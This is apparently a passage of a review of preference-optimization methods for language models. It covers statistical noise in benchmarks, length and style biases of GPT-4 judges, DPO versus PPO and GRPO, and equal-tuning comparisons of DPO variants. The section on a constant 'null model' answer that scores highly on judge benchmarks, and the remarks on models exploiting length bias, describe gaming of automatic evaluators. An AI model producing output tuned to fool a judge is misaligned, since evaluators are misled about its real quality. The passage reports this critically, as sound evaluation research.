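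Chance could easily explain ORPO's lead over Zephyr and SimPO's lead on Arena-Hard with the Llama chat model. It could also explain KTO's 3.1-point lead over DPO on the OpenAssistant data. SimPO's two AlpacaEval 2 leads with Llama 3 are individually of borderline statistical significance. But SimPO was ahead in all four setups, and its largest lead is more than three standard errors, so luck with the prompts can't plausibly explain the four leads together.

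Tuning can add to the error. Suppose a group tries 12 equally good settings, scores each on the benchmark and publishes the best score. If the errors are independent, the published score will be too high by about 1.6 standard errors on average, or nearly three points at a win rate near 50%. Using the same prompts for every setting makes the errors similar and the effect smaller. The standard error also leaves out random variation in training. Repeating a run with the data in a different order produces a slightly different model, and the group would have to train several copies to measure how much the score varies.

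MT-Bench often fails to detect real differences between models. In Li and colleagues' tests, it clearly separated only 23% of pairs of leading models. The near-tie between DPO and SimPO on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

More prompts would help, and they are affordable. A benchmark would need about 5,000 prompts for a two-point gap near 50% to be twice its standard error. At AlpacaEval's rate, that would cost about $60 per model. AlpacaEval's developers found that 150 prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models, but those models had win rates from 15% to 95%. Benchmarks that worked well for telling GPT-4 from Alpaca stayed about the same size when researchers later used them to compare DPO variants.

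### Length bias and its correction

Dubois and colleagues showed how much AlpacaEval 2 rewarded long answers by adding one sentence to the prompts given to GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo scores exactly 50% against itself. Without any change to the model, asking for as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information lowered the rate to 22.9%.

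By March 2024, this bias had distorted the public leaderboard. A version of Mistral trained with DPO had a win rate of 34.9%, and one trained with KTO had 33.2%. Both ranked above Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, which had 29.0%. The two Mistral models' answers were nearly twice as long as Claude's. Dubois and colleagues note that when they corrected for length, open models trained on preferences lost the most places, which fits the idea that such models had been exploiting the bias.

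The correction is a statistical model of the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(\text{model}+\text{length}+\text{instruction}\big)$$

The first term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the last accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and it levels off, so making a very long answer longer changes it little. After fitting these terms to the judge's choices, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, if the length term is 0.4 on a typical prompt and the other two add up to −0.8, the raw chance of a win is σ(−0.4), or 40%, and the corrected chance is σ(−0.8), or 31%.

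After the correction, Claude 3 Opus had a win rate of 40.4%, the DPO model 30.0% and the KTO model 29.7%. The gap between the DPO and KTO models fell from 1.7 points to 0.3. This comparison did not isolate the effect of the two losses, because the DPO entry generated 16 answers to each instruction and kept the best. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and the corrected win rate became the standard AlpacaEval 2 score. Meng and colleagues used it to evaluate SimPO, whose length normalization also discourages needlessly long answers.

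The correction removes only part of the length bias. With the detailed and concise prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's corrected win rate still ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and an older GPT-4's from 21.6% to 33.8%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B scored from 23% to 29% after the correction, depending on how long its answers were told to be. That range is almost as wide as SimPO's largest lead over DPO. Setting the length term to zero may also remove part of a real advantage when a longer answer is better because it contains something useful.

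### Style over substance

Judges also reward surface features that are harder to measure than length. After reading the judgments, AlpacaEval's developers concluded that automatic judges give more weight to an answer's style than to its content, including its factual accuracy. When only one of two answers contained a list, their GPT-4 judge chose that answer 69% of the time, and crowd-workers chose it 61% of the time. The developers thought that crowd-workers also often put style ahead of facts.

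Li and colleagues found the same weakness in Arena-Hard when they changed the instructions given to Llama 3.1 70B. Asking for more detail raised the model's score from 44.5 to 53.5, and it scored 37.5 when told to avoid Markdown formatting.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues separates style from knowledge more clearly. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 3,000 good conversations, which raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 35.2 to 37.3. They thought the small dataset had quickly taught the model a style that GPT-4 rated highly. Training on about 77 times as much conversation raised the MMLU score to 47.1 but left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged at 6.00, so a group that checked only MT-Bench would have missed the gain in knowledge.

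Judge models also miss plain mistakes. In a test on ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these questions when asked directly. The failures fell to six when it solved each question before judging, and to three when it was shown a reference answer it had produced separately. Arena-Hard's prompt also has the judge solve the problem first, but this is only a partial remedy. With that prompt, the newer GPT-4o scored about 57% on *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judge models on which picking one of two answers at random would score about 50%. Tests with fixed answers need no judge, but a correct answer in an unexpected format may still score zero.

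These biases are a particular problem for DPO research because GPT-4 often labeled the training data as well. If GPT-4 rates answers with lists slightly too highly, its ratings in UltraFeedback will favor those answers, DPO will train the model to write more lists, and a GPT-4 judge will score the model's answers higher. The win rate will rise whether or not anybody finds the lists helpful. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of the same circularity with human labelers.

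### A high score for a constant answer

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported the most extreme result on benchmark validity. It tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt, which achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 8.99 in the original MT-Bench results, and the best SimPO model reached 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2.

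The paper presents this mainly as a proof of concept, and anyone who read the response would see that it was useless. The result proves that a text can score near the top of all three benchmarks without answering a single question, so a high score alone doesn't establish that a model is good. It isn't evidence that the developers of any DPO variant cheated. But training that rewards whatever the judge scores highly could move a model a little in the same direction without anyone intending it, and a meaningless gain of three or four points would be much harder to recognize than a constant answer.

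### What defenders say

Defenders of these benchmarks can fairly answer some of these criticisms by pointing out that human judgment, the obvious alternative, has many of the same faults. In AlpacaEval's tests, crd-workers chose the clearly longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the GPT-4 judge, and a single worker predicted the majority's choice less well than GPT-4 did. Chatbot Arena's voters may also be swayed by surface features, so Dubois and colleagues call the site a "silver standard".

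Known biases can also be measured and removed. Li and colleagues extended the length correction to headings, bold text and lists. With this style control, the version of Llama that wrote in more detail went from nine points ahead of the ordinary version to about two points behind it. When they also applied style control to the votes on hard prompts in Chatbot Arena, the rank correlation between Arena-Hard and those votes reached 0.986. Using GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together as judges also raised the original Arena-Hard ranking's correlation with the human ranking from 0.932 to 0.965.

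A judge model's bias towards its own answers seems to be a smaller problem than its bias towards long ones. Zheng and colleagues didn't have enough data to say whether the first bias existed. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order. Claude rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers above its own. But Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher, and Anthropic's lower, than people did.

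These replies work well against accidental bias in comparisons between very different models. They are weaker for small differences between similar models, because style control removes only the features that someone has listed. The constant answer also got around the length correction easily. AlpacaEval's own documentation recommends the benchmark as a quick substitute for human evaluation on simple instructions during development, and warns against relying on it for important decisions such as whether to release a model.

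The second premise required checks that were quick, cheap and reasonably accurate. GPT-4 judges met all three conditions for questions such as whether DPO improves on SFT alone in a large model, where the difference is often large. For ranking DPO against its own variants, they were still quick and cheap, but they were reasonably accurate only when the gap was large, appeared in several setups, and also showed up in tests that don't depend on a judge's preferences.

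### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Judge models are still widely used. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combined improvements from several DPO variants, relied on AlpacaEval 2 and described AlpacaEval as fast, cheap and replicable. *FairJudge* (2026) calls judge models a practical way to evaluate models and to train them on preferences. It lists judges trained specifically for this work, some with explicit grading criteria and some for many languages, and cites surveys that treat robustness as an open problem. Most of the measurements of bias above come from GPT-4 and other models of 2023 and 2024. Today's judges are much more capable and may well make fewer of these mistakes, but those measurements can't show whether they do.

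In *Style-Debiased DPO* (September 2026), Yamamoto and Kawahara tried to train a model to answer questions about documents it had studied. They used reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. About two thirds of the model's answers were already factually right, so most pairs differed mainly in style, including length and wording. Ordinary DPO learned that difference and did not make the model more accurate.

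Yamamoto and Kawahara's remedy uses a judge model to find the training pairs in which both answers are right. It then reverses the preference in those pairs and weights them so that the overall push towards the reference style cancels out. If two pairs in five differ in their facts and three only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of two thirds, and the style signals add up to 2 − 3 × ⅔ = 0. The researchers relied on the judge to sort the training data but measured accuracy on questions with known answers, and it improved.

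## Whether direct preference optimization matches reinforcement learning

The first claim of progress in this field was that DPO works at least as well as PPO and is much easier to use. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and dialogue. Developers of later methods mostly compared them with DPO, so their claims depend partly on this one. However, the PPO models in the original comparison may have been weak baselines, and groups that worked harder on PPO got a different result.

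### The original experiments

The sentiment task was the most controlled. GPT-2 large had to write positive continuations of film review openings. An existing classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final scores, so Rafailov and colleagues knew the true reward. Across 22 training runs, they varied how tightly they held the policy to the reference model. Every 100 steps, they measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores during training.

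That last result is a little suspicious. PPO with the true reward was trained to maximize the same quantity it was graded on, so nothing could have beaten it if the algorithm had worked perfectly. DPO's lead means that PPO fell well short of the optimum, even though Rafailov and colleagues had normalized its rewards and further tuned its settings. Either PPO is hard to get right, or their implementation still needed work.

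In the test on Reddit posts, GPT-4 compared summaries from GPT-J models trained with each method against summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's held up much better. In the test of GPT-4 as a judge, human raters preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time, which is unlikely to be luck because the standard error is about three points. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

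The dialogue experiment was the weak point because it had no working PPO model. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public one trained by others on the same Anthropic data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base version of Pythia 2.8B. They instead used best-of-128 sampling as a "rough proxy" for PPO. In this method, the SFT model generates 128 answers to each prompt, and the one that a reward model scores highest is used. DPO did about as well as this or better. Best-of-128 is a demanding baseline, but it can only select from answers the SFT model already generates, whereas PPO changes the model. The experiment therefore showed that DPO improved on SFT, but not how it compared with PPO.

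### What better-tuned PPO could do

A weak PPO baseline was easy to produce in 2023, judging by how many small details Huang and colleagues later had to get right. Once those details were right, PPO needed fairly little tuning. They used one learning rate for every stage and model size, without searching for the best value, and repeated the training with four random seeds. As judged by GPT-3.5, their models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters wrote better summaries than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

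In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), based mainly at Tsinghua University, asked why DPO models did best on academic benchmarks when the most successful products, such as ChatGPT, were trained with PPO. They found three changes that improved PPO: rescaling the advantages (which measure how much better an answer did than expected) to a standard range, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy instead of keeping it frozen.

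These changes mattered most for programming. On introductory problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises with automatic tests, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model trained with SFT solved 38.6% within five attempts. Basic PPO cut this to 18.0%, while PPO with all three changes raised it to 44.4%.

Xu and colleagues then compared this version of PPO with DPO and iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the model generates new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains the model on the new pairs. The dialogue scores in the table come from a reward model that Xu and colleagues did not use in training.

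| Task and model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Reward-model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming, Code Llama 34B | Solved within five attempts | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Programming contests, Code Llama 34B | Solved within ten submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

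Tuning contributed little to PPO's lead in dialogue, since basic PPO already scored 0.706. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, it rated PPO's better in 42% of cases, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties. On the safety data, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful, according to the dataset's evaluation model.

The contest result shows how badly DPO can fail, but it is little evidence of how a working DPO model would compare with PPO. The score fell from 15.2% before training to zero because the run broke the model, which then wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO didn't always improve on the SFT model either. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, it solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly less than the SFT model's 30.0%.

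### A smaller gap on equal data

Xu and colleagues had focused on improving PPO, and Rafailov and colleagues on DPO. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had less at stake and ran a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with both methods on five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO and PPO's reward model used the same preference pairs, up to 60,908 of them. They then tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following.

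PPO's average score was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. PPO was better at programming (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

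The choice of data made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm.

| Training applied to Tülu 2 13B | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 |
| DPO on Anthropic's human preferences | 57.8 |
| PPO on Anthropic's human preferences | 57.9 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback | 62.2 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 |

Switching from Anthropic's data to UltraFeedback raised DPO's score by 3.2 points and PPO's by 4.3, whereas switching from DPO to PPO added 0.1 points on Anthropic's data and 1.2 on UltraFeedback. The best model scored 6.0 points above the SFT model, and DPO with good data accounts for 4.2 of those points. When Ivison and colleagues built the UltraFeedback pairs from GPT-4's separate ratings for each criterion instead of its single overall score, DPO gained 0.7 points, which equals PPO's average lead over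 DPO.

The pattern was similar with Llama 3 8B, which averaged 64.1 after DPO and 64.9 after PPO, or 65.8 after PPO with a larger reward model. But when Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and programming prompts to the setup with the larger reward model, the average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. PPO was better when it worked, but a reasonable-looking change could make it fail. For a group with little money, DPO on the best available data would have been a sensible choice in 2024.

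### Answers missing from the data

A leading explanation for why PPO does better with the same labels is coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the answers that a policy might give. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data compares only A and B, with A chosen. The table shows two policies that DPO could reach with β at 0.1.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
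|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.659 | 0.05 |
| Second policy | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.659 | 1.81 |

Both policies make A twice as likely as B. The DPO loss for this pair depends only on that ratio, so it is the same for both policies, even though the second nearly always answers C. If C is nonsense, the second policy is useless despite having the same loss.

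PPO would treat the two policies very differently, because it generates answers during training. About nine in ten samples from the second policy would be C, and the reward model would score each one. The KL penalty would also be 0.18 points for the second policy and only 0.005 for the first. But the reward model was not trained on C either and might score it too highly. PPO would then push the policy towards C until the KL penalty stopped it.

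Xu and colleagues proved more generally that any policy maximizing a fitted reward model under the KL penalty also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss could never result from RLHF. Their example depends on a reference model that gives C a probability of exactly zero, which a real language model never does.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by the largest factor *C* by which a policy can raise the probability of any answer above its value under the reference model:

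$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

DPO's guarantee requires this bound to hold for every policy. For RLHF, it only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because the penalty keeps the final policy within that limit. If the reward model's scores always lie between −*R* and *R*, the divergence can't exceed 2*R*/β. In both cases, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times *C*√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on answers from the reference model. RLHF's *C* is never larger than DPO's and may be much smaller.

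For real language models, these bounds are too loose to give precise predictions. In the earlier worked example, the reference model gave the chosen answer a log-probability of −60. A policy that always gave this answer would raise its probability by a factor of about 10²⁶. Song and colleagues acknowledge that *C* can be very large for RLHF too. The theory gives a good reason to expect PPO to have an advantage, but measuring its size requires experiments like Ivison and colleagues'.

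Moving probability to answers outside the data can also improve the policy. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues' paper, a prompt has a rude, a neutral and a polite answer, each with a probability of one third, and the policy has a single parameter for politeness. The data contains only the rude and neutral answers, and people prefer the neutral one. DPO increases the politeness parameter, and the probabilities might become 9%, 24% and 67%. The neutral answer has become less likely even though it was the chosen one, as in likelihood displacement, but the polite answer has gained the probability that the other two lost. If people like politeness in general, the policy has improved by giving an answer that no labeler saw. Whether this happens depends on how the model generalizes from the pairs.

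### Training on the model's own answers

On-policy data addresses the coverage problem directly. If the second policy in the table generated new pairs, about one in six would pair C with A or B. Labelers would reject C, and the next round of DPO would make C less likely.

Xu and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in their safety experiments. They first trained Llama 2 7B with SFT on safe answers from a safety dataset. After DPO on the dataset's existing pairs, the model gave safe answers 71.8% of the time. When they instead used answers generated by the SFT model and labeled by a reward model, the rate was 86.7% after one round of DPO and 99.7% after a second.

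A theoretical analysis, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), explains why the benefit of on-policy data can build up. With a fixed dataset, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes four times as much data. With on-policy data, each improved policy generates a more informative next batch, and the error can shrink much faster. The proof assumes a far simpler policy than a language model.

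Newly generated answers can help DPO even without labels. Song and colleagues proposed HyPO, a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh answers from the policy. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, averaged over three training runs, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. HyPO needs no reward model, but its win rate was still lower than published PPO results on the same task.

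### Online DPO against GRPO

By 2025, many researchers had moved from PPO to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler algorithm based on it. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. For example, if two of eight answers to a math problem are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25. The correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25 and become less likely. The group average replaces PPO's value model. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the group has no effect on the model.

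In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested whether GRPO's advantage over DPO comes from its loss or from its fresh data. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers before training. In online DPO, the current model wrote new answers at every step. In semi-online DPO, the model that wrote the answers was updated less often, for example every 10 steps. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the general chat answers. For the models trained on mathematics, the table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For the models trained on chat, it gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o.

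| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. Their difference in mathematics was well within the standard error, and each led on one of the chat benchmarks. Both clearly beat offline DPO, even though its pairs came from the starting model itself and only became out of date as training went on. Fresh data therefore seems to matter more than the choice between these two losses. But the data needn't be perfectly fresh, since updating the model that writes the answers only every 100 steps still gave 58.9% on Math500.

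The chat gains warrant more caution because the reward model scored long answers higher and the models' answers grew longer during training, although Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which checkpoints to keep. Training on chat alone with online DPO also lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. The researchers tested only one starting model, and DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly until they adjusted the optimizer.

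Online DPO also loses much of DPO's computational advantage because, like reinforcement learning, it requires sampling answers during training and scoring them with a reward model or some other automatic check. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 Nvidia H200 processors for training and at least 8 more for generating answers, while a single eight-processor machine was enough for SimPO. Semi-online DPO recovers part of the advantage because it can generate many answers in parallel between updates.

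Offline DPO has continued to do poorly against reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 52.4% on questions about cause and effect after DPO and 93.5% after GRPO. After an initial round of training, DPO added only 1.4 points, while more SFT added 19.2, PPO 41.1 and GRPO 42.5. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that a version of GRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. Both comparisons change the loss and the source of the data together, so unlike the work of Lanchantin and colleagues, they can't separate the two effects.

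DPO sometimes does better than reinforcement learning. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained models to follow a document in the prompt when it contradicts what they have memorized. On one test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the document by 9.2 percentage points, averaged over four runs. The two GRPO versions that they also ran four times raised it by 0.6 and 1.7 points, which could have been chance.

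The comparison favoured DPO because its 4,500 preference pairs directly taught the model to follow the document, while four of the five GRPO versions rewarded something else, such as correct answers to ordinary questions. The fifth rewarded following the document but gained only 0.8 points in a single run. One possible reason is that the starting model seldom followed the document, so GRPO had few good answers to reinforce. DPO is less limited by this because a preference pair can contain an answer the model would never have written. But GRPO still added almost nothing when Gupta and Gupta first used SFT to make good answers more common.

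## Whether the variants beat the original under equal conditions

The second claim of progress is that later losses improved on DPO. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons run by the inventors of the newer methods, who have much more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. When results depend heavily on the settings, unequal tuning alone can produce a lead. Meng and colleagues write that tuning is crucial for all the offline methods, including DPO.

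Getting DPO to work can be difficult. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tried to use the Anthropic preference data on which Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO. They could not reproduce the DPO baseline with the official code. With the TRL library, results varied a lot between runs and DPO did no better than SFT, so they dropped the dataset. Almost any new loss would have looked better than that baseline.

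### Giving every method the same treatment

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods. In the main comparison, each method started from the same SFT model and trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs with the same batch size. The researchers tried at least six values of β for each method, usually with three or four learning rates. All the experiments together took 651 GPU-days, or about $31,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier.

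ORPO and a similar method called ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) did not fit this procedure, because they combine SFT and preference training in one stage and have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues made SFT a separate stage, dropped the SFT term from both losses, and multiplied the log-odds by a tunable β. The table shows the effect of the separate stage alone, for Llama 3.1 8B trained only on UltraFeedback.

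| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO, one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| ASFT, one stage | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ASFT | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

The separate SFT stage raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.3 points, to about the level of DPO. Keeping the SFT term in the second stage cancelled the benefit, and ORPO then scored only 13.4. Tuning β added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in a setup that also used UltraChat. On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. These effects are at least as large as many of the gains that inventors of new losses have claimed.

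DPO also needed tuning. Its best β was 0.003 for chat with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1 for mathematics with Qwen 2.5 7B. A paper that used the usual 0.1 in the chat setup would have compared its new method with a poorly tuned DPO baseline.

The search for settings was not perfectly equal across methods. For mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 13 values of β for ORPO and six for DPO, but only one learning rate for SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B. They also chose each method's settings by its best results, which favors methods with more attempts. ORPO had this advantage over DPO on the mathematics tasks but did not beat it.

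### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The next table gives results after tuning. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks with fixed answers, so they don't depend on a judge model.

| Method | Type of loss | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
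| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score but the lowest mathematics scores of the pairwise methods. Its 2.5-point lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is just within the margin of error of about 2.7 points for the gap. Meng and colleagues reported a 7.5-point lead using the slightly older Llama 3 8B and the same two training datasets. In the newer comparison, DPO scored about three points higher than in theirs, and SimPO about two points lower.

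All eight methods improved greatly on SFT, which scored 2.6 on Arena-Hard and 22.2 and 24.0 in mathematics. Preference training made a much bigger difference than the choice of loss.

The clearest pattern is the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. If the chosen answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one −0.6, adding 1 to both leaves the DPO loss at 0.371. A simple pointwise loss, −log σ(*r*(chosen)) − log σ(−*r*(rejected)), rises from 1.04 to 1.18, mainly because the rejected answer's score is now positive. Pointwise training works to correct such shifts, even though they don't change which answer ranks higher.

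Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this work uses up capacity the model could otherwise use for difficult pairs. They expect this to matter only for tasks of medium difficulty, since an easy task leaves capacity to spare and a very hard one is beyond the model either way. Their results fit this idea. On Reddit summaries, an easy task, all eight methods had win rates between 87% and 93%, and on chat with a 3-billion-parameter model the differences were small and mixed. But they judged the difficulty of each task partly from the results, so the explanation still needs to be tested on tasks with difficulty measured in advance.

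Another weakness of comparing the two groups is that the methods differ in more than the type of loss. A better test keeps the scoring formula fixed and changes only whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. ORPO and ASFT allow this test because both use log-odds, and Gorbatovski and colleagues ran it for two more published formulas.

| Scoring formula | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
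|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward-KL version of DPO | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise loss did better every time, by small margins at 7 billion parameters and by 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14 billion. The table also limits Gorbatovski and colleagues' conclusion that the scoring formula is secondary. At 14 billion parameters, ordinary DPO scored 32.8 and the pairwise forward-KL version scored 28.4. This gap is larger than any in the table between pairwise and pointwise losses, so a poor formula clearly hurts performance. The popular formulas give similar results, perhaps because people stopped using the bad ones.

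Other broad comparisons are weaker evidence about which loss is best. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO and several variants on 13 benchmarks, with and without SFT. They found that training on a small subset of the data often gave nearly the full benefit, and that the methods improved performance in mathematics but helped little with complex reasoning. But according to Gorbatovski and colleagues, the study used a single model size and a fixed β, so its rankings could reflect which methods happened to suit that β. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, with 17 algorithms and about 3,500 training runs. According to *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, it also covered only one model size, so it could not show whether the ranking changes as models grow.

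### Twenty losses on school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* is a March 2026 study by a single researcher, Xiaoyi Li. Its main experiment compared DPO with 19 other losses. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model five times with each loss, using a different random seed each time. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, and the score was the percentage of 1,319 GSM8K test problems the model answered correctly. The whole project included about 240 training runs, took around 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705 at $3 per GPU-hour.

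Eleven losses averaged higher than DPO and eight averaged lower. The table gives the top four, the bottom three, plus KTO and DPO from the middle.

| Loss | Average accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | – | – |
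| BetaDPO | 45.8 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two losses were equally good. Researchers often call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, and by that standard ORPO and DPOP beat DPO. But at that threshold, each test of two equally good losses has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 19 independent tests of losses exactly as good as DPO, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%.

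The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. Only SimPO's result is significant at that threshold, and SimPO was worse than DPO. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives the same result.

The same problem affects the research literature as a whole, where nobody corrects for it. If 100 groups each invented a loss exactly as good as DPO and tested it once at the 0.05 threshold, two or three would find a significant improvement by luck, and those groups would be the most likely to publish.

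### Failing to show a difference

The data are not strong enough to support Xiaoyi Li's conclusion that changing the loss has a negligible effect, worth about one percentage point. From the reported averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead over DPO runs from about 1 to 7 points, or from about −2 to 10 points after allowing for 19 tests. The experiment therefore did not show that ORPO was better, but a large advantage remains possible.

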